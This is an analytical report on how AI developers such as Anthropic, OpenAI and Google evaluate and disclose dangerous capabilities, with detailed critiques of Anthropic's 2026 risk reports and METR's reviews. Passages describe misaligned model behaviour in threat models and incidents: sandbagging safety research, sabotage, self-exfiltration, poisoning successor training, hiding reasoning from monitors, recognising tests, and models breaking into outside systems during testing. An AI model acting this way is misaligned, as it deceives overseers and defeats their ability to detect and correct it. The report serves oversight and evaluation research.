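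OpenAI published biology results for o3 without explaining why they put the model just below its threshold for biological risk, or what results would have put it above. It described one of the four tests as reaching saturation, meaning that scores were getting too high for the test to distinguish better models. On the other three, o3 matched or beat human experts. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would have put them over the threshold. For hacking, OpenAI stated that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level capture-the-flag exercises. One of the models, Deep Research, had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not say what percentage would be sufficient.

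Anthropic changed how it used a test without explaining why. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 3.7, it said a set of biology questions was saturated and no longer "a valid rule-out evaluation". In the Claude 4 system card, it reported that its models were below the threshold on the same questions and did not mention its earlier view.

Stein-Perlman also thought that companies were underestimating their models because of poor elicitation. On part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24. METR had earlier scored Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51, a much larger difference than the one between the two models, though Anthropic stated that its scores and METR's were not directly comparable. Google's score on its only test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Stein-Perlman describes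 these examples as cherry-picked, because companies publish too little for a systematic analysis.

Nobody in the 13 comments under the post says they speak for a developer, and the companies do not seem to have replied elsewhere. The commenters who addressed the evidence disagreed about which way it was misleading. One said the published hacking results were too low because Claude Sonnet 4 could already find unknown software flaws. Another defended high thresholds because real work requires long-term memory and continuous learning, which current tests don't. If so, a model might need to do extremely well on the tests before it was dangerous. This is a plausible defence of the companies' conclusions, but it is also the kind of assumption Stein-Perlman wanted them to write down.

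Stein-Perlman's doubt about whether any of this mattered now looks too pessimistic. Companies' test results had seemed unlikely to affect their decisions much, but in 2025 several companies added safeguards because of their results. By that August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI were all saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, as Stein-Perlman noted in a later post. For those models, a claim of low biological risk has to depend largely on safeguards. The current version of STREAM does not cover red-teaming, a common way of testing safeguards.

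### An unstated assumption may still be true

Comparing a report with a checklist can show that a developer left an assumption unstated. Showing that the assumption is false requires evidence from outside the report, such as a new experiment or a record of what happened after release.

On the hacking benchmark CyberSecEval 2, other researchers got far higher scores than Meta by giving models better tools. Stein-Perlman calls Meta's reasoning from its original low scores "totally wrong", but agrees with its conclusion that the model did not have dangerous hacking capabilities.

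A developer can state every assumption and still be wrong. Suppose the developer in the invented hacking example had written that attackers get only one attempt, and had described its 40 tasks in full. The developer would do well on a checklist, but its claim would still fail if attackers could try ten times. Stelling and colleagues similarly note that, under their own scoring, a company can get credit for defining a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model.

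The STREAM checklist's 28 questions cover elicitation and, to some extent, the validity of the proxy task, but not whether the developer's list of threats is complete or whether the model might have recognised that it was in a test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for organising published results, deliberately leaves open whether a score is good enough for safety, because the answer depends on the use and the jurisdiction.

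The developer's staff may have discussed an issue at length even if the report doesn't mention it. The most useful product of such an audit is therefore a list of questions for the developer.

### Newer system cards

System cards have become much longer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted 122 pages in the Claude 4 card, 36 of them about severe risks. A reviewer in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card* put Anthropic's June 2026 card at 319 pages. Reed and colleagues also had the impression that reports had become more detailed.

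It is less clear whether the extra pages contain the missing assumptions. Reed and colleagues recommended repeating their comparison on newer models, and STREAM states that updates are expected. Neither a repeat comparison nor an updated STREAM seems to have appeared, so there is no like-for-like measure of progress.

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, is the closest thing to a 2026 audit. It compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depended on Anthropic's internal testing software, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. Anthropic gave more information than its competitors about test contamination, which is when a model has seen test questions during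 training, but it had stopped publishing some details.

Simula also criticised how Anthropic presented the information it did publish. The card included the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. According to Simula, Anthropic put this "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". A checklist would still give credit for the disclosure. The researchers found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and considered the problem common to the industry.

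They also found that Anthropic had added a background safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without telling the user. An outsider who tests the public version to check the scores may therefore get a low score because of the safeguard, and could wrongly attribute it to a lack of ability.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found technical information in over 90% of them, but safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies engaged less with its survey in 2025 than in 2024. The Stanford team had to gather the information itself for six companies, including Anthropic and xAI.

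Newer cards can also be harder to follow because they rely on older ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues partly by comparison with Fable 5, which the company had rated as posing very low alignment risk. It states that Opus 5 is not more capable overall and shows no new concerning alignment properties. This sensibly avoids repeating an assessment, but any error in the Fable 5 assessment would carry over to Opus 5, and readers have to look for some of the assumptions in another document.

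### Reasons for leaving things out

One good reason for developers not to publish everything is that the test material can itself be dangerous. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), points out that some tests may need detailed questions and answers about making weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. It recommends that evaluators describe how they made and checked such a dataset, possibly with synthetic examples, and share the contents only with vetted recipients. Reed and colleagues suggest redacting the most sensitive parts of an example question, such as the name of a pathogen, as OpenAI did in 2024. The danger therefore seems to justify keeping a test private, but not withholding every example of what it contains.

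Contamination is another reason to withhold test questions. If a developer publishes them, later models may learn the answers in training and score highly without having the ability. ISED argues that evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion of the questions to prevent this, because companies could use the published ones to generate similar training material. Publishing a single example would do little harm. In a dangerous-capability test, contamination would tend to make a model look more dangerous than it is, which is the safer error. However, a model that had seen the questions might also learn to recognise the test.

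Commercial secrecy is the hardest reason for an omission for outsiders to assess, because only the company knows what its methods are worth. It applies most clearly to elicitation, where the details might help competitors as well as attackers. Reed and colleagues propose that a company give the full details to an independent third party, which would state publicly whether the testing followed good practice. Under STREAM, a developer gets credit for this arrangement when it explains that it left something out for security reasons.

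None of these reasons explains why reports leave out confidence intervals or human scores. The expert scores that Reed and colleagues added to the Gemini results came from papers that were already public. It also isn't obvious why a company would need to keep secret which results would have changed its conclusion. A likelier explanation is that precise statements are easier to hold against companies. Stelling and colleagues note that detailed commitments may create legal liability, and that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. They regard this exposure as part of what makes a framework useful, but it also gives companies a reason to be vague.

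Outside reviewers with access to confidential evidence could fill some of the gaps. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for third parties to verify developers' safety claims using such evidence. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) reports that METR has assessed the risks from internal AI use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and that these companies let METR examine their strongest internal models. The paper expects developers to have only weak incentives to mislead in their reports, partly because the reports leave a written record, but it accepts that outsiders without access can struggle to confirm that the reports are accurate.

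Such reviews also have limits. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that this section of Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a survey about how the company used its models. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic, but it did not review whether leaving it out of the report was appropriate. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Such control could let a company keep an unstated assumption out of the reviewer's report as well as its own.

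## Two published risk claims followed down to their evidence

Checklists can show what many reports leave out, but not how much a particular conclusion depends on the missing part. That requires tracing a single claim to its evidence. Anthropic's risk reports suit this because the company explains much of its reasoning, and because METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed parts of them, often with access to unpublished material. This section traces two claims, one from February 2026 about what a model can do and one from August about what models might do of their own accord.

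### A "very low" risk from automated research

In February, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research and development as very low. The worry is that AI models could do most or all of the work of advancing fields such as robotics, energy, cyberwarfare and AI itself. Very fast progress could upset the balance of power between countries, for example if an authoritarian government gained a growing lead in AI. Models with dangerous goals could exploit technology they had helped invent. If models automated AI research, AI might improve so quickly that many other risks arrived at once. Anthropic's best guess was that this threat was the most likely of all the threats from AI to transform the world.

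The claim therefore covers research in every important field. Its main evidence is a survey in which 16 employees judged whether Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic called its most capable model, could replace a junior colleague. Five steps connect the survey to the claim.

| Step | What has to be true | Did Anthropic state it? |
|---|---|---|
| From research in any field to AI research | Models will automate AI research no later than other dangerous research | Yes, by calling AI research an "early proxy", but without an argument |
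| From catastrophe to full automation | Partial automation can't speed up research enough to be dangerous | Only by asserting that it was enough to rule out full automation |
| From full automation to one junior researcher | A model that can't replace a junior researcher can't run a whole research programme | Implied by the comparison |
| From the model's ability to staff opinion | Employees can judge what the model could do with better tools | No |
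| From survey answers to "very low" | An answer of "under 50%" means that the chance is very small | No |

Anthropic used AI research as its proxy because it understands that field best, but this familiarity doesn't justify the assumption that models will automate AI research before other fields. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) considers the assumption likely to be correct but asks for an explicit argument, with evidence such as comparisons between models and human experts in several fields. METR did not investigate the point deeply because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons. If a model could greatly speed up work on pathogens while still being a mediocre AI researcher, the proxy would not reveal that risk.

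METR had a stronger objection to treating full automation as the danger point. It thought models could massively speed up AI progress by doing all the engineering, running all the experiments and analysing all the results, even if people still chose the overall direction.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry allow for this possibility, because they apply to models that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic judged that its models did not meet this threshold either, but it based that judgment on an analysis of full automation. The survey had some evidence about acceleration, because employees estimated that the model had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Doubling each person's productivity need not double the pace of research, because researchers still have to wait for computers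 to run their experiments. But Anthropic did not explain how large a gain would be worrying.

The comparison with a junior researcher is easier to defend. Replacing one junior employee should be easier than replacing everyone, so a model that can't do the first probably can't do the second. But a model that can't replace the employee might still speed up everyone else. Anthropic's staff said that Opus 4.6 couldn't manage ambiguous week-long tasks, but the company also thought it might be approaching the level of junior researchers on well-defined tasks with clear success criteria. If much of the research consists of such tasks, a model like this could speed it up considerably.

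### When the task tests saturate

Anthropic relied on a survey because its task tests could no longer settle the question. In one internal set of tests, the model had to improve machine-learning code and train small models. Opus 4.6 saturated or nearly saturated most of these tasks. Another set used scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on. On that set, Anthropic's threshold for ruling out equivalence to a junior researcher was 0.6, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613.

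The model's score of 0.613 doesn't show that it was as good as a junior researcher. The threshold came from the test designer's judgement and may have been too low. A score of 0.59 would have supported the claim of low risk. Because the model scored higher, Anthropic looked for other evidence, and still concluded that the risk was low.

The other two sources of evidence were weaker substitutes. Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 hard software-engineering problems, or 47%, which left room for better models to score higher. But fixing software is only part of research. Anthropic also tracked how quickly its models were improving, to see whether AI was speeding up their development. It estimated, with low confidence, that progress had been fairly steady for about a year.

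The difficulty has continued with newer models. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. Saturation is most troublesome for this kind of claim, because a developer needs its tests most when a model nears the dangerous level.

### Sixteen answers

The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model act in steps). Anthropic reported that "none of the participants believed" the model met the threshold. METR saw the questionnaire and found that this sentence made the result look stronger than it was.

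The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%. If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, Anthropic could have published the same sentence. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%", or letting people enter any percentage.

Five of the 16 employees did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic sent them direct messages and concluded that they had either been forecasting a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so the follow-up could lower the estimate of risk but not raise it. If any of the other 11 had misread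 the question in the opposite direction, the follow-up would not have caught the mistake.

One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but counted the response with the rest. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) considered this a significant problem because Anthropic had treated a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR removed the complaint from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

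The questionnaire may also have encouraged low answers. It told employees that the survey was a main input for "ruling out or in" a higher safeguard level, and a label above the most important question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered this and the small sample minor issues. It was more concerned that employees might be poor judges, partly because of its earlier controlled trials of how AI affects developers' work. It especially doubted that people who had spent little time using a model could estimate the most it might achieve with better elicitation.

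A larger survey with better options would still have limits. Employees of the same company see many of the same demonstrations and talk to one another, so they may all make the same mistake.

### A right conclusion from a broken chain

METR rated the main statements in Anthropic's argument separately. It agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research and that the risk of catastrophe was very low. But it gave a rating of "uncertain" on whether the first statement was enough to establish that the risk was low. In the notation used earlier, METR accepted C but was not convinced that Anthropic's T and K entailed it.

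METR accepted the conclusion because it had other evidence. Its own tests suggested that the model could not do the research, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it was substantially automating a dangerous field. With only Anthropic's published evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

This matters even though the answer was right, because Anthropic could have made the same argument and published the same rating for a dangerous model. A more dangerous version of Opus 4.6 might still be unable to replace a junior researcher but let the existing researchers make progress five times as fast. The task tests would still be saturated, and employees could still truthfully choose "under 50%". We therefore can't use the argument to distinguish that model from the actual one.

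The outside evidence also has limits that a sound chain would avoid. Months of public use could support the claim when METR published its review in May, but not a decision to release the model in February. That use is also weak evidence about the next model, and METR restricted its agreement to Opus 4.6 and less capable models. If Anthropic had justified each step, it could have repeated the argument for a new model and seen which step no longer held.

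Anthropic's wording also became stronger within a single section. It first wrote that its evidence about capabilities was sufficient to consider the risk "low for the time being", and later called the risk "very low, due to the capability limitations noted above".

### A "low" risk from misalignment

The argument for the August claim is longer and more explicit. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from "very low but not negligible" for the corresponding threat in February. It defines misalignment roughly as processing inside a model that a reasonable person who fully understood it would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable, or that conflicts with the principles Anthropic has set for the model. The change in rating drew most of the press coverage, although The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters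 off* (2026) describes a gap in the biological safeguards as more serious.

Anthropic considers eight pathways to catastrophe. A model could weaken safety research by quietly holding back effort or by sabotaging particular projects. It could help future misaligned models by hiding flaws in code or poisoning their training data. It could copy itself out of the company, or keep running inside it without authorisation. It could also undermine the work of other AI developers or the decisions of major governments.

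The February and August ratings cover slightly different threats. In February, Anthropic included models that "make more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". The August version explicitly excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a detailed commentary by the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026). The rating went up even though the definition became narrower in this respect. Mowshowitz objects that a model can do great damage as a side effect of pursuing another aim, which eight pathways built around deliberate harm may not capture.

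Within the eight pathways, Anthropic divides misalignment that arises naturally into three kinds: known, unknown and pervasive, and unknown and context-dependent. Pervasive misalignment would appear in a wide range of situations, and context-dependent misalignment only in particular ones. The risk from each kind is the product of three factors:

risk = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

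The total for the eight pathways is the sum of these three products. Anthropic makes the following claims about the factors, and about risks outside the sum:

- Claim 2: the expected harm from known misalignment is low.
- Claim 3: unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.
- Claim 4: the expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low.
- Claim 5: safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment.
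- Claim 6: safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment.
- Claim 7: the threat modelling is sufficient.
- Claim 8: the risk from misalignment that someone deliberately engineers is low.

Mowshowitz points out that the formula is true by definition, so it can help organise an argument without supplying the numbers. Anthropic's factors are mostly verbal ratings, and nobody can multiply "very unlikely" by "somewhat likely" without first choosing numbers for them. By Mowshowitz's account, the claims imply a "very low" risk for the eight pathways, which Anthropic raised to "low" because of increased uncertainty. Mowshowitz agrees with this cautious adjustment, but it makes the published rating depend partly on a judgement about how much to add for uncertainty, which readers can't derive from the seven claims.

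Mowshowitz rejects Claim 7. If a company thinks of eight threats and prepares for them, its success against those eight is weak evidence about a threat it did not think of. A fairer check would have other people propose pathways Anthropic had not considered and see whether the existing safeguards would also work against those.

### The claim that the others depend on

Claim 1, which the list above omits, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Such capabilities would let a model deliberately undermine Anthropic's methods for checking and controlling it, for example by planning harm without leaving signs in its written reasoning. Anthropic's evidence comes largely from tests in which models did poorly at reasoning without writing out the steps, keeping relevant thoughts out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and misbehaving only when it would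 go unnoticed.

Claim 1 affects several factors in the formula, though it is not one of them. Much of the support for the other claims is that Anthropic looked for severe misalignment and did not find it in earlier models, in its alignment assessment (a set of tests and investigations before release), or in its own use of the models. These observations are reassuring only if a misaligned model would have behaved in ways Anthropic could detect.

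Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being severely misaligned before any checks. If it is, the checks have a 5% chance of missing the misalignment when the model lacks covert capabilities, and a 95% chance when it has them. Suppose also that the checks never raise a false alarm, and that in this case they find nothing.

If we know that the model lacks covert capabilities, passing the checks lowers the chance that it is misaligned from 10% to about 0.6%. If we know that it has them, the chance only falls to about 9.5%, so the checks provide almost no evidence. If there is a 10% chance that it has covert capabilities, whether or not it is misaligned, the chance of misalignment falls to about 1.5%. About two-thirds of this remaining risk comes from the possibility that the model is hiding its misalignment. Making the checks ten times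 less likely to miss a misaligned model without covert capabilities would only reduce the 1.5% to about 1.1%, so better evidence for Claim 1 would be more useful than further checks of the same kind.

The argument about safeguards depends on Claim 1 too. Part of the case for Claim 5 is that a model would usually need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic would need to catch only one. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of detection, the chance of catching at least one of 20 attempts would be about 99%. But if the model used a method that the safeguards could not detect, the chance would be zero for any number of attempts.

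Claim 1 is hard to test directly because a model that was good at hiding things might also hide that ability. Anthropic includes this kind of problem in its list of limitations. The first is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and another is that they might recognise tests more often than it believes. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also accepts that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. In this respect the August argument is better than the February one about automated research, because readers can see which assumption to challenge. Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now, but is sceptical of the evidence for it.

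### What past good behaviour can show

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6, written in February, gives an earlier version of the argument, which shows when Anthropic thinks the absence of warning signs should count. People had used the model's predecessor, Opus 4.5, widely, including for important work, without seeing signs that it was consistently pursuing dangerous goals. The report concludes that Opus 4.6 probably had no such goals either, because its training and capabilities were similar.

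Anthropic said that it could not use this argument for every future model. The predecessor must have been trained in a similar way and must not be dramatically less capable, and Anthropic must have seen enough of its use to notice warning signs. A misaligned model might also behave well for months to avoid getting caught, in which case its record would not be good evidence of alignment. Anthropic thought that current models were very unlikely to adopt this strategy without earlier, clumsier failures that would have alerted the company.

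It also tried to support the claim without relying on past behaviour. When its researchers deliberately trained misaligned models, they found it hard to make the misalignment subtle. Models trained to lie about certain information readily admitted it when pressed. This is some evidence that misalignment would be noticeable, but most of the models in those studies were less capable than Opus 4.6, so the result supports the claim only if it carries over to a stronger model.

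Anthropic also argued that its training tasks were too narrow to encourage a model to seek power. To check, it gave Opus 4.5 the training code and asked it to score each task environment from 0, for no concern, to 100. No environment that Opus 4.5 graded scored above 18, but it failed to grade a small minority. This was a practical way to examine a large amount of code, but it means the evidence about one Claude model's incentives depends in part on another Claude model being a competent and honest judge.

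In March, METR (2026) reviewed this earlier report and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. Evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and METR knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, so it could have missed more. As with automated research, METR was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

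The October review of the August argument was a more limited check. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and the METR reviewers did not change their conclusions during publication. Reviewers who see only the report can find gaps in its reasoning, but they can't check whether Anthropic describes the underlying test results and transcripts accurately.

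How Anthropic searches those transcripts can change what it finds. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic first found three incidents through an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts. It later discovered a fourth in relevant transcripts that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no other case of similar severity. The wider search is much stronger evidence that there were no others, but it again relies on Claude's reports. METR's *Updates* (2026) records that a staff member found new weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring.

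### A threshold that changed from a job to a speed

The February survey used an older standard, which was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Under the policy Anthropic adopted that month, the threshold was whether a model could fully automate or "dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. Anthropic then updated the threshold again, and when it returned to automated research in August, it discussed whether AI had doubled the pace of research.

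The newer wording addresses METR's complaint about partial automation, because research can double in speed while people still do some of it. Mowshowitz found it harder to parse but acceptable. Companies also need to be able to correct bad thresholds, since a company that could never relax its rules would have a reason to avoid strict ones. Mowshowitz's concern is that a commitment to act at a threshold is worth little if the company can rewrite the threshold when a model is about to cross it, so a change at that point should need a much stronger justification.

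A numerical threshold needs a starting point and a way to measure research, even though it looks easier to check than a description of a job. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would now be working without AI, so the company has to estimate it.

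The public report also sounded more certain than the private one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the public version described research as faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

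METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed what it calls Anthropic's "early warning threshold". These two views are compatible, because an early warning should come before the danger. But they mean Anthropic can no longer rely on its February argument that risk was low because its models were below the threshold. If the models are above it, the low rating needs another justification.

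Alongside the review, METR published a broader study of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. According to Brinsa, most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR's main calculation, which used an index combining many benchmarks, gave a factor of about 1.9 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty was distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

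These estimates are so close to 2 that the definition can decide whether they reach the threshold. METR roughly estimated that AI accounted for 80% of the increase by October. If the overall pace had exactly doubled, AI's share would amount to a factor of 1.8, which is below 2. But AI may already have been helping during METR's starting period. If it had made research 10% faster then, and had caused all of a later 1.9-fold increase, the factor compared with no AI would be about 2.1.

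The measured gap between two models also depends on the test. Mowshowitz notes that Model 2, an internal Anthropic model, was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the combined index, or about a month of progress. The gap was much larger on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, where Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Mowshowitz guesses that the index underestimates Model 2 because Anthropic did not give it many general skills that the company's internal work didn't require. If so, the index could miss some of the improvement that matters most for automated research.

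At least one METR employee went further than the review. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) quotes Ajeya Cotra's view that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already. Outsiders will find it hard to settle the disagreement because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but it noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

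## Experiments on scoring: how the metric changes the answer

Anthropic's Model 2 looked barely better than Mythos 5 on one measure and much better on another, but those measures came from different tests. Evaluators can see a metric's effect more directly by keeping the model the same and changing only how they count success or how much effort they allow. Researchers have done this several times since 2025, and some of the resulting differences are large enough to move a model across a threshold.

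### One right answer or all of them

On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about faulty laboratory procedures, OpenAI had o3 pick a single answer from a list. It scored 59%, the same as the earlier model o1, so the test seemed to show no progress. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must identify all the correct answers. Reed and colleagues report that when SecureBio later used this format, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. The easier format may have stopped distinguishing between models this good. OpenAI had also used an early version with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole difference between the two sets of results.

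Asking for a single answer assumes that the user already has a short list of possible explanations and needs only the best one. A novice whose experiment has failed usually has no such list and may have several things to fix. SecureBio's format allows for several faults but still supplies the list. OpenAI removed the options from another test, ProtocolQA, and clearly explained the change.

A strict format can also make a small improvement look large. Suppose each question contained five statements and the model had to judge all five correctly to get credit. If its errors were independent, a model that was right about 81% of statements would score 35%, and one that was right about 85% would score 44%. A four-point gain in accuracy on individual statements would produce a nine-point gain in the score. The nine-point gain would still be the better measure of improvement if a single wrong judgement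 ruined the experiment.

### How long the attacker keeps trying

Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and evaluators usually cap the number a model may use on each task. This keeps testing affordable, but it also builds in an assumption about how much an attacker would spend.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular raised their token limits far above the usual level. Models solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That model would gain about 5.4 points per doubling and, if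 the pattern continued, would reach 50% at around 650 million tokens.

An attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. A developer that stops at 2 million tokens is therefore assuming that the attacker gives up after spending a few dollars. That assumption might fit a casual attacker, but not a gang that expects a large ransom. Irregular suggests also reporting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. At $10 an attempt, a 5% success rate means $200 per success, which the gang would probably consider cheap.

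A low token cap used to matter less because many older models got stuck early, and giving them more tokens mostly wasted money. AISI saw this change in models from about November 2025. The tests stayed the same, but the assumption that a larger budget would make little difference became false. AISI cautions that its samples were large enough to show this effect but too small to estimate success rates precisely.

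Attackers can also start again after failing. AISI tests this with simulated company networks, including one called The Last Ones, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. If GPT-5.5's true chance is 30% per attempt and the attempts are independent, its results look very different under different counting rules:

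| What counts as success | Chance | Whom the rule would suit |
|---|---|---|
| A single attempt works | 30% | An intruder who gets locked out after one failure |
| At least one of ten attempts works | 97% | A criminal who can retry freely or has ten similar targets |
| Five attempts in a row all work | 0.2% | Someone who needs every operation to succeed |

With only ten attempts, 3 successes are consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even at 7%, a criminal with ten attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. But AISI gave the models initial access to simulated networks that had no active defences. On a defended network, early failures might alert someone, in which case the ten-attempt figure would overstate the criminal's chance of success.

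Counting any successful attempt also assumes that the attacker can tell which one worked. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested how much this matters for six models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Models could submit up to 999 answers per run. In one condition the system reported whether each answer was correct, and in the other it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. Resubmitting helped on every benchmark, but feedback on correctness mattered most for a set of difficult expert questions and a set of real software repairs. A hacker can usually see right away whether a break-in worked. Someone following a biological protocol might wait weeks to find out, so a score that allows many attempts with instant feedback could overstate how much the model would help them.

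Larger budgets help more on some tasks than on others. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI thinks more computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. A modest cap may therefore be adequate for testing a claim about medical advice but badly misleading for testing one about hacking.

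### Half the time or nearly always

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it predicts the model will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people.

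To calculate the horizon, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It uses expert estimates where it has no reliable times. The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β is how sharply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. From h and β, METR can work out the horizon for any success rate p:

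p horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

If β were 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon. In practice the gap can be wider. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes, while its 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes. These figures imply that β is about 0.6. The same curve would give a 98% horizon of about one minute and a 10% horizon of about 480 hours.

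The one-minute and 480-hour figures aren't reliable measurements. METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and the curve fits poorly at the short end, where models occasionally fail very easy tasks. But the calculation shows how strongly the answer depends on the chosen success rate.

The right success rate depends on the threat. A criminal who attacks thousands of small organisations can tolerate a tool that fails nine times out of ten, so even the 50% horizon may understate the danger. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) points out that other tasks are worth automating only at 98% reliability or more, because mistakes have serious consequences and are hard to spot. Secret sabotage by a model probably also needs high reliability, since one clumsy attempt could expose it. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours might therefore be a serious hacking risk but a poor saboteur.

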